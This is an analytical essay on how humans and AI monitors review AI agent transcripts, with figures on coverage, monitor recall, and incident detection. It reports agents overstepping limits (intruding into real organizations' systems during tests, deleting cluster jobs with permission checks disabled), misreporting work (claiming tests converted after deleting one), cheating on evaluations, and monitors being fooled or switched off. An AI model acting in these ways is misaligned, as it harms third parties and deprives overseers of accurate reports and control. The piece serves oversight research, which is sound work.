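A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that the system misses some agent use and that monitoring can be turned off in simple ways. The rates have probably risen since. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

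### Reading that nobody counts

The published figures leave out engineers who read their own agents' transcripts, and nobody has published how many transcripts employees open. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists this kind of "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" separately from automatic monitoring. OpenAI's employees also reported some incidents themselves, and IT Brief UK says the monitor had flagged all of them.

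Even a lot of informal reading would leave most transcripts unread. If 5,000 employees each read 20 transcripts a week (both numbers are invented), they would read 100,000. That is 2,000 times as many as the formal reviewers read, but only 0.1% to 0.2% of Anthropic's total.

Researchers also read transcripts when they test a new model or investigate an incident, and engineers review some of the code that agents write, but the 50 doesn't include either activity. The figures also don't cover customers, whose agents may do very different work.

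The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample, so people probably see much more than 0.0001% of the serious misbehavior. How much more depends on how good the monitors are. But the monitors flag output that could be harmful, and an ordinary mistake, such as noting a chair's price as €84 instead of €96, wouldn't meet that criterion. For such mistakes, the formal review adds almost nothing to what the engineers happen to read.

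### Three incidents among 141,006 runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. In some of these tests, Anthropic and its partner Irregular had mistakenly left the internet connected, though the instructions said there was no connection. The search for incidents started on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to the systems of real organizations. The earliest was in April.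 Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed.

The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had such signs. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

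The case is close to a natural experiment on the effect of coverage, because the transcripts were as readable in April as in July. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of looking for them. The fourth went undetected for about seven months, mostly because nobody was looking and then briefly because the search didn't include the right files.

Occasional reading would probably not have found any of the six bad runs. Someone who read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts, or about 1,400, would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of opening at least one of them. A 50% chance would have required reading about 11%, or more than 15,000 transcripts.

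Automated checks also covered few transcripts. Anthropic admits that it monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to rud.is, the incidents occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at that rate, it had about a 1% chance of checking any of the six runs. If it sampled single requests instead, it might have checked about four of the 1,881 actions in the longest run it describes, and those four could easily have looked harmless.

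Random reading works much better when bad runs are common. In late July, the AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs agents took unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet. Someone who read ten of the 122 transcripts at random would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one of those runs. But according to Holistic AI (2026), the institute noticed the problem because its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

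Other incidents at Anthropic came to light in different ways.

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Three intrusions during tests, from April on | A search of stored transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An intrusion during a test in January | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| An agent deleted a large number of computing jobs | People noticed that the jobs were gone |
| Agents refused parts of a task | A manual review three days later |

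Only the refusals, which Webull reports, were found by people routinely checking the agents' work. Companies may not publish problems that their staff catch early and fix, so the table probably understates how useful routine checking is.

### Would a reader have recognized the intrusions?

The transcripts contained signs that the models were acting on real systems. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and then carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a person doing the exercise would probably have realized by then that it was no longer a simulation.

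A reader might still have missed it, because the model's explanations were mostly reassuring. In 72% of its actions, the model described what it saw as part of the simulation. In 27% it didn't address whether the evidence was real, and in only three cases, about 1%, did it clearly say that it was. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems.

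A reader would also have started with the false belief that the internet was disconnected, because the instructions at the top of the transcript said so and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew otherwise. Code reviewers often miss wrong assumptions because they share them. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read the model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

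The transcripts' length is another obstacle. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 41 seconds per step, the rate estimated from MP-Bench, 1,881 actions would take over 21 hours to read. Anyone with much less time would have to skip most of the run and could miss the model's clearest statements of doubt, which took up only a few lines.

A reader who only followed Claude's account of its work could well have believed it, but one told to check whether each address was real would probably have found the problem quickly, as Anthropic's search did. Even knowing what had happened, Anthropic in July described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, partly because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the model's reasoning was biased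 and its behavior reckless.

People don't always act on the flags they receive, either. Anthropic also uses monitors to find flawed training environments, the exercises on which models learn. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What the transcripts were worth afterwards

Once somebody knew that something had gone wrong, Anthropic could use the transcripts to work out which organizations to warn and to rule out hundreds of millions of other runs. It also published one of the transcripts so that others could examine it.

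Anthropic also used the transcripts for experiments, which showed an effect that reading alone could not have. It restarted the model from points in the middle of a run, changed what the model saw, and recorded whether it behaved differently. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of the replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it saw, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

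Much of this value depends on a complete record that software can search and replay, whether or not people can easily follow it. But it also mattered that people could understand the record. Anthropic says it mainly relied on reading what the models did and the reasons they gave, and that it trusts this and the models' answers to follow-up questions more than its newer techniques.

An Anthropic employee whose use of AI wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted jobs on the cluster. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

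Stored transcripts can also be checked later if a monitor fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological material and its logging of flags were off in conversations between contractors and its models. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the stored conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff then checked by hand the 62 unrelated to deliberate testing and found no misuse that would have helped an attacker, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). These were chats rather than agent runs, but the same method would work for agent runs.

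*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. METR's small team had AI do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on it, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the money went on the fragments. The team still had doubts about whether the AI's account was accurate.

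An investigation also comes after the harm. The intruding runs had already reached real systems, and the deleted jobs were gone. At the office that bought 400 chairs, reading the research agent's transcript would explain the €38,400 bill but not reduce it, though it might prevent the same mistake on the next order.

### How developers check their own agents

Outside the labs' monitoring teams, the person most likely to open a transcript is the one who gave the agent its task. In interviews published in June 2026, developers said they rarely monitored agents in real time and did most of their checking on the finished output.

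Checking only the output misses problems that the agent's summary leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format and deleted a test it couldn't convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, then reported the tests as converted with a green check mark. The developer could have discovered the deletion by reading the reasoning or comparing the files, but not from the summary.

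Developers leave most of the details to the agent. According to Anthropic, people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a coding session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change or which commands to run. To check those decisions, a developer has to look up what the agent chose.

Anthropic has also measured how often users interrupt Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users interrupted it in about 5% of steps and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it work without manual approval more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. These rates don't measure how much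 either group reads, because people can read a step and see no reason to interrupt.

In the same study, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones. Oversight was therefore less common where mistakes are probably more likely and harder to spot.

### What approving a command achieves

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports figures from an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approve 97% of these requests. People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

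People caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so they let through about six out of seven. The 97% approval rate is much less worrying. It doesn't show that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine.

Signal detection theory suggests that most of this comes from people's reluctance to reject commands. If dangerous commands were rare and both figures describe the same requests, people rejected about 3% of the safe commands and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. The students who judged edits to an agent's skills had an only slightly higher d′ of 0.9, but they were much more willing to reject things. At the same d′ of 0.8, people would have stopped about 64% of the dangerous commands if they had rejected a third of the safe ones.

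Few developers would put up with that many rejections, since each one interrupts the work. The request also shows them only the command rather than the whole transcript, so they may not know why the agent wants to run it. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has just copied it, but can be disastrous otherwise.

### Do agent products push people out of the loop?

In August 2026 Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that agents push people out of the loop, and much of the evidence on how people use agents supports them. Every pause for a person slows an agent down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they expect competition to push companies to remove such delays. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes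 over 90% of its code*. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers who can't keep up will either approve work without properly checking it or hand the checking to more agents.

Anthropic has made automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so software rather than the user now checks most commands. The best argument for this change is that users' own checks were not doing much good. If the trial's figures hold in ordinary use, the change makes users safer even though they see less. *Unless* argues that people should instead set limits beforehand, have the system enforce them, and keep a record of what happens within them.

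This is convincing for permission requests, but a limit can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the agent that deleted the jobs had its permission checks turned off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. Companies and customers need a way to find out that a limit has failed, and a record that nobody reads doesn't give them one.

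Limits also work only for dangers that somebody thought of. A rule can stop an agent from deleting files or spending more than €40,000, but it can't easily stop the agent from copying the wrong price off a web page, because reading pages and writing down prices is what the agent is supposed to do.

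## Tests of AI monitors that choose what people read

Usually, an AI monitor reads every transcript and people read only the ones it flags. This is because no staff could read them all, and a model might catch errors that a fixed rule can't, such as a price that an agent copied wrongly from a web page.

Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags. People who read only flagged transcripts can't catch a larger share than that, however carefully they read:

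share caught = recall × share of flags people read × share of flagged errors they notice and act on

If a monitor flags 80% of errors, and people read every flag and catch half of the errors they read, they catch 40% of all errors. If clearer transcripts helped them catch every error they read, they would catch 80%, because they never see the other 20%. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes the same limit in coding agents that start by choosing which files to look at. If the agent leaves out a file, no later step can find a bug in it.

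People can exceed this limit only by also reading transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. In the example, reading a random 1% of those would add 0.1 percentage points (20% × 1% × 50%).

### Scoring monitors against human graders

To measure recall, researchers need transcripts that people have already graded. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built monitors that look for four flaws in tests of AI agents: the agent could see the answer, a tool was broken, the agent could pass by guessing, or the task didn't say what form the answer should take. Each monitor was a set of instructions given to GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded transcripts from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a flag. People graded 742 transcripts on the same scale.

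The study summarizes each monitor with a score called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the monitor flags every bad transcript and nothing else, and it is low if either number is low.

| Flaw | Model | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% | 14% | 0.74 |
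| Passing by guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Visible answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 16% | 0.50 |
| Visible answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% | 3% | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% | 11% | 0.37 |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Broken tool | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 8% | 0.14 |

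Monitors with the same F1 score can differ in the share of bad transcripts they find, and that share matters most here. Both monitors for visible answers score 0.50, but one finds 70% of the bad transcripts and the other finds 42%. An office with time to check the extra flags should prefer the first, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms but can't catch errors in transcripts the monitor doesn't send them.

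Broken tools were hard to judge because commands fail in most agent runs, and the monitor had to know whether the designers had intended the failure. One test deliberately leaves out software so that the agent has to install it, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault. Refusals are much easier to detect because agents usually state them in plain words. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for a monitor that detects whether an agent refused its task. A good score on refusals is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch the €84 chair.

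Some of the recall figures are also very uncertain. The 74% for broken tools is based on ten confirmed cases and has a confidence interval of 42% to 100%. To find enough bad transcripts, Mohl and colleagues graded a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, then corrected for this. The correction can be large. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 graded transcripts with an unclear answer format (70%), but its estimated recall is only 25%, because each of the six it missed represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody graded.

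Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 bad transcripts per flaw. That would require grading 1,000 transcripts if one in ten were bad, or a million if one in 10,000 were. At half an hour each, a million transcripts would take 500,000 hours to read. An office whose agents rarely fail would have to plant errors instead, which is also difficult. When the researchers deliberately gave agents the answers, the agents often ignored them and did the task honestly, leaving little for a monitor to find.

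### When the graders miss errors too

All these scores are calculated as if the human grades were correct. Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders probably missed some flaws in long transcripts and often had reasonable disagreements, and that a well-tuned monitor might outperform the graders.

Suppose 1,000 transcripts include 100 bad ones, and a monitor flags 80 of these along with 20 good ones. Its recall and precision are both 80%. The graders find only 50 of the bad transcripts, mostly ones that are also easy for the monitor to detect, and the monitor has flagged 48 of those. Measured against the graders' labels, its recall is 48/50, or 96%, and its precision is 48/100, or 48%, because 32 of its correct flags count as false alarms.

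The graders could then recheck every transcript the monitor flagged and find the 32 bad ones they had missed. Measured precision would correctly rise to 80%. But the graders would now know of 82 bad transcripts, 80 of them flagged, so measured recall would rise to 98%. That calculation leaves out the 18 bad transcripts that both the graders and the monitor missed.

Mohl and colleagues' graders could see the monitors' output while grading the 742 transcripts, so the reported recall figures may be too high. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the output from graders and having them read unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones.

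### Searches for refusals and cheating

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the UK AI Security Institute's search of its 6,390 hacking-test transcripts. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that one model kept refusing. They then used software to measure the transcripts and found that about 30% of that model's runs went on for roughly 800 messages, nearly all of them apologies for not complying. The model's low score therefore didn't show that it was unable to do the tasks.

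This was common enough for a few readers to discover. Someone who read ten of that model's transcripts at random had a 97% chance of seeing at least one such run. The institute also had GPT-4.1 check a subset of the transcripts, message by message, for particular statements. This cost about £30 per statement for 90 long transcripts, or 33p per transcript, far less than half an hour of an expert's time. But the institute only spot-checked the results, so the monitor's recall is unknown.

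Cheating is rarer. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes a search of old test transcripts by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. One agent was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check instead. Another was supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

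In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. An average of 5 or more counted as a detection. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with monitors that flag too much, since people can remove false alarms later. Telling the monitors the intended solution made them much more reliable.

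CAISI reported successful cheating in 4.8% of the transcripts from one test of hacking skills, but found agents copying a fix from newer code in only 0.1% of the transcripts from a coding test. Someone who read 100 random transcripts from each test would almost certainly have seen a case of the first kind, but would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing one of the second. CAISI calls these rates lower bounds. People confirmed every successful case it reported, which removes false alarms, but nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

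Asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace a monitor. When the UK AI Security Institute later looked for cheating in its own tests, it found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many cases.

### Most flags are false when errors are rare

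A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces 10,000 false flags for every million good transcripts. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad and recall is 80%. A million runs then include 100 bad ones, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 9,999 good ones:

share of flags that are real = 80 ÷ (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

Reading all these flagged transcripts would take about 5,000 hours at half an hour each. The monitor is still very useful, because the same number of transcripts chosen at random would contain one bad run instead of 80. But a team that reads 50 flagged transcripts a week, about as many as people review at Anthropic, would see a bad run only about once every two and a half weeks.

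| False-alarm rate | False flags per million runs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

The monitors in Mohl and colleagues' study had false-alarm rates of 3% to 16%. Their precision reached 69% only because flaws were common in the tests. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, the precision of GPT-5.4's monitor for guessing would fall from 62% to less than 0.1%.

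The people who read the flags also face the prevalence effect, because only 0.8% of the flagged runs are bad. Cancer was about as rare in the mammograms that the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study read at work.

A second monitor can remove many false flags, but it will usually remove some correct ones too. If it keeps 80% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, people receive 64 bad runs and 100 good ones. They have far fewer runs to read, but they can now catch at most 64% of the bad runs, down from 80%.

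### Measured gains from choosing what to review

In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested a different way of choosing what people read. Their system fills in tables of results from clinical trials, with 133 values per publication. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of its pages, and another searches the text for relevant pages. If the two disagree about a value, or a separate check of the cited page doesn't confirm it, the system sends the value to a person. In the chair example, if a second research agent had noted €96, the disagreement would have exposed the first agent's €84.

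The system flagged 15.6% of the table cells, and these contained 40% of the errors. About one in four flagged cells contained an error. Reviewing the flagged cells raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells at random. A fairer baseline is the better of the two agents working alone, which was 92.3% accurate before review and 93.5% after random review. Reviewing the flagged cells beat that last figure by 1.75 percentage points.

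Ahuja and colleagues made this calculation without human reviewers, assuming that people would correct every error in the cells they reviewed. If people corrected only half of those errors, accuracy would be about 93.5% with flags and 92.9% with random review of the better agent, so the advantage of flags would shrink to 0.6 points. Even perfect reviewers would not see the 60% of errors in the unflagged cells.

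AI assistance made human reviewers faster and more accurate in a trial by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles in which the defendant had never responded. For each of seven legal requirements, the students decided whether the papers, about 55 pages per case, contained the necessary evidence. Some students worked unaided, while the others also saw an AI recommendation on every requirement, with quotations linked to their source pages. The students with AI assistance were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

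Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. Going by the published precision and recall, wrongly rejected requirements fell from about 145 to 77, while defects caught rose only from 67 to 75 out of 89. Six of the eight additional catches involved the same requirement, that the creditor not ask for more money than in the original complaint. The new display in the third Microsoft study also reduced false alarms but didn't increase catches.

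The monitor's recall didn't limit how many errors these students could catch, because they reviewed every requirement, whatever the AI recommended. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted a few on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

Even the unaided students caught a far larger share of serious defects than the court did. They rejected 8 of 11 cases with a defect serious enough to bar judgment. In a sample of 92 real requests, the researchers found such a defect in six, but the court hadn't rejected any on these grounds. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes. Experiments may therefore greatly overstate how many errors people catch in a busy office.

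### The case for replacing human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents should replace most human code review because they can meet every goal of review more cheaply, people can't properly check code that agents write, and the remaining benefit of human review no longer justifies its cost. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person. The paper contains no new experiment, so the argument depends on earlier evidence.

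The most convincing claim is that human review can't keep up. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Reviewing that much code at 200 to 400 lines per hour would take 25 to 100 hours a week. The case study compares this with the arrival of FORTRAN in the 1950s, when compilers began to write the machine code that people had written by hand. But it cautions that coding agents, unlike compilers, guess what vague instructions mean and may change their own tests.

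In experiments, reviewers catch about half of the bugs, so human review gives some assurance, though it is poor. Monperrus also says that human review of agents' code gives only an illusion of assurance, which goes too far. Monperrus mainly cites figures on review comments at Microsoft, which don't give a detection rate.

Whether agents do better depends heavily on the task. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs written as code. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, far fewer than human reviewers miss in the experiments on ordinary code. But the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Monperrus's cost calculation leaves out the work of sorting out these false alarms.

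The court trial offers some support for Monperrus. Averaged over the seven requirements, the AI alone was right about 93% of the time, unaided students 88%, and students with the AI 94%. Students with the AI did about five points better than unaided students but only about one point better than the AI alone, and that one point may be chance.

When Mohl and colleagues ran one of their GPT-5.4 monitors repeatedly on the same transcripts, agreement between runs was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This contradicts Monperrus, who calls agents' reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict.

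### Blind spots that models share

The most serious objection to replacing human reviewers is that the reviewing model may overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Monperrus accepts this risk and suggests using several agents, possibly based on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree.

As with human reviewers, a second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family tend to miss the same errors because their training is similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models from the same developer and the most accurate models. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for a second model to catch.

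In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested models from different developers as reviewers of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The errors found by the two models also overlapped less than those found in two reviews by the same model.

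Part of the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Two reviews together still missed over 40% of the errors, far more than models missed in the hardware test, though the reviewing models are now several generations old.

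Requiring every agent to approve also raises the number of false alarms. If three agents each wrongly reject 10% of good changes, and their errors are independent, together they block about 27% of good changes.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer that sees only the code can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. An AI reviewer that received only the chair report would be no better placed than a person to catch the wrong price.

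Monperrus wants people to step in when the agents report that they are unsure or when a change is risky. The agents' recall then again limits how many errors people can catch, because people never see a mistake in a routine change that every agent confidently approves. Someone would still have to read some of the approved changes, or plant errors among them, to find out how often that happens.

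## Calculating how detection falls as the number of agents grows

People have a limited number of hours for reading, whether they choose transcripts at random or read the ones an AI monitor flags. Suppose the readers have H hours a week in total, each transcript takes t hours, and the agents produce N transcripts a week. Then:

coverage = min(1, H ÷ (t × N))

The "min" stops coverage from going above 100% when the readers have time to spare. Multiplying coverage by the detection rate, d, gives the share of all errors that people catch:

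share caught = d × min(1, H ÷ (t × N))

This example assumes an office has five readers who each read transcripts for 30 hours a week, or 150 hours in total. If each transcript takes half an hour, they read 300 a week. The example also assumes that one transcript in a hundred contains an error and that the readers catch half of the errors in the transcripts they read.

| Transcripts per week | Coverage | Share of errors caught | Errors present | Errors caught |
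|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 3 million | 0.01% | 0.005% | 30,000 | 1.5 |

The readers do the same work and catch the same number of errors in every row. Catching half of the errors in 3 million transcripts would take 50,000 readers.

These inputs are illustrative, and the number of readers and their hours are invented. The half hour comes from experts who labeled failed runs for benchmarks, and the 50% comes from small experiments such as those by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. No company seems to have published a detection rate for its own reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't tested its human review step extensively, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

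The next table changes the inputs within the range that researchers have measured or estimated, for an office with 3,000 transcripts a week.

| Change to the example | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| 14 minutes per transcript (short benchmark runs) | 11% |
| 40 minutes (coding transcripts) | 4% |
| 2 hours (estimate for a run of 156 steps) | 1% |
| 65% detection (best display for a web agent's runs) | 6.5% |
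| 39% detection (worst display) | 4% |
| 17% detection (pessimistic estimate for rare errors) | 1.7% |
| 6% detection (deliberate sabotage) | 0.6% |

The 6% comes from the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cite, in which 94% of developers detected nothing.

The half hour and the 50% come from different tasks. The people who checked the web agent only had to accept or reject an answer, which took them about four minutes. If the office's readers also took four minutes per transcript and were as accurate as those people (54%), they would catch about 40% of the errors in 3,000 transcripts and 0.04% of the errors in 3 million.

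### How many agents one person can follow

The number of transcripts depends on how many agents each person runs. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom usually ran three coding agents at once. One had given small jobs to 20 agents.

Long and colleagues also cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. Keeping up with one agent that never paused would therefore take six to nine people. A developer who did nothing but read could read 4% to 5% of the text from three such agents and less than 1% from 20. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for people. If they wait 80% of the time, as Anthropic reports for its own sessions, the developer could read about a fifth to a quarter of the text from three agents and 3% to 4% from 20.

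Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. Nobody had to read all that to trust the result because a computer had checked the proof, but few office tasks can be checked that way.

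### Skim many transcripts or read a few carefully?

If readers spend less time on each transcript, they can open more transcripts, but they catch fewer of the errors in each one. The best time for an office to set per transcript depends on how quickly the chance of finding an error rises as readers spend longer.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a curve from search theory. If a reader checks for V minutes, the chance of finding an error that is there is:

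chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reader takes to find an error. The formula assumes that a reader who hasn't found the error yet has the same chance of finding it in the next minute, however long they have been reading. If a reader has a 50% chance of finding the error in half an hour, κ is about 43 minutes.

With this curve, skimming more transcripts catches more errors than reading fewer of them closely. Five minutes with a transcript gives an 11% chance of finding an error in it. If six transcripts each contain one error, spending five minutes on each catches 0.65 errors on average, compared with 0.5 for spending the whole half hour on one.

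But people rarely start finding errors in the first minute. The reading times from one benchmark suggest that its experts needed about nine minutes to understand the task. If the 50% chance comes entirely from the other 21 minutes, a reader who stops after five minutes finds nothing. Some errors may also get easier to find as the reader learns more about the run. For example, an offer's expiry date may appear at step 8 but matter only at step 70. A curve that rises slowly at first and then steepens describes detection over time better.

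The table shows how many errors the five readers would catch in 150 hours under each curve if every transcript contained one error. If only one transcript in a hundred contained an error, they would catch a hundredth as many.

| Minutes per transcript | Transcripts read | Errors findable from the first minute | Nine minutes to understand the task | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 196 | 0 | 34 |
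| 15 | 600 | 176 | 108 | 95 |
| 30 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 45 | 200 | 129 | 139 | 158 |
| 60 | 150 | 113 | 122 | 141 |

All three curves give a 50% chance of detection at half an hour, but their best reading times are very different. If readers can find errors right away, they should read as fast as possible, though even the fastest skimming would catch only 39% more errors than half-hour reading. If they need nine minutes to understand the task, the best time is almost exactly half an hour. If they start slowly, it is about 40 minutes.

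Lijo measured how detection rises with the amount of checking, but for an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, one of which was wrong, and could look up only a limited number of lines in the companies' filings. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup per brief, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. Nine lookups would therefore catch about three errors if spread across nine flawed briefs, but only one if all were used on the same brief.

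That result favors skimming, but each rate comes from only 25 briefs. The reviewer's first lookup also checked the figure that was wrong about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Some planted errors may have looked odd, such as a figure that appeared twice because it belonged to another company. A person would also need time to read each brief, which an AI reviewer processes almost instantly.

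Nobody seems to have measured how the share of errors people catch in agents' transcripts changes with reading time. In one of the older experiments, people who read for two to four hours found about twice the share of faults that others found in up to two hours, so the shorter readings didn't clearly catch more per hour. An office could measure this for its own readers by planting errors in transcripts and randomly assigning reading times.

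Dubois and colleagues suggest a compromise: reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in about half of them the error entered during the first fifth of the run. However, a reader who skips the middle may still miss the tool output that contradicts the error.

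### When reading pays for itself

Even when readers catch a tiny share of all errors, reading one more transcript can be worth the time. With the first-minute curve, one minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, where q is the share of transcripts with an error. If a missed error costs c minutes of work later and a caught one takes R minutes to fix, each find saves c − R minutes. Lijo shows that checking pays only when q is above:

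break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

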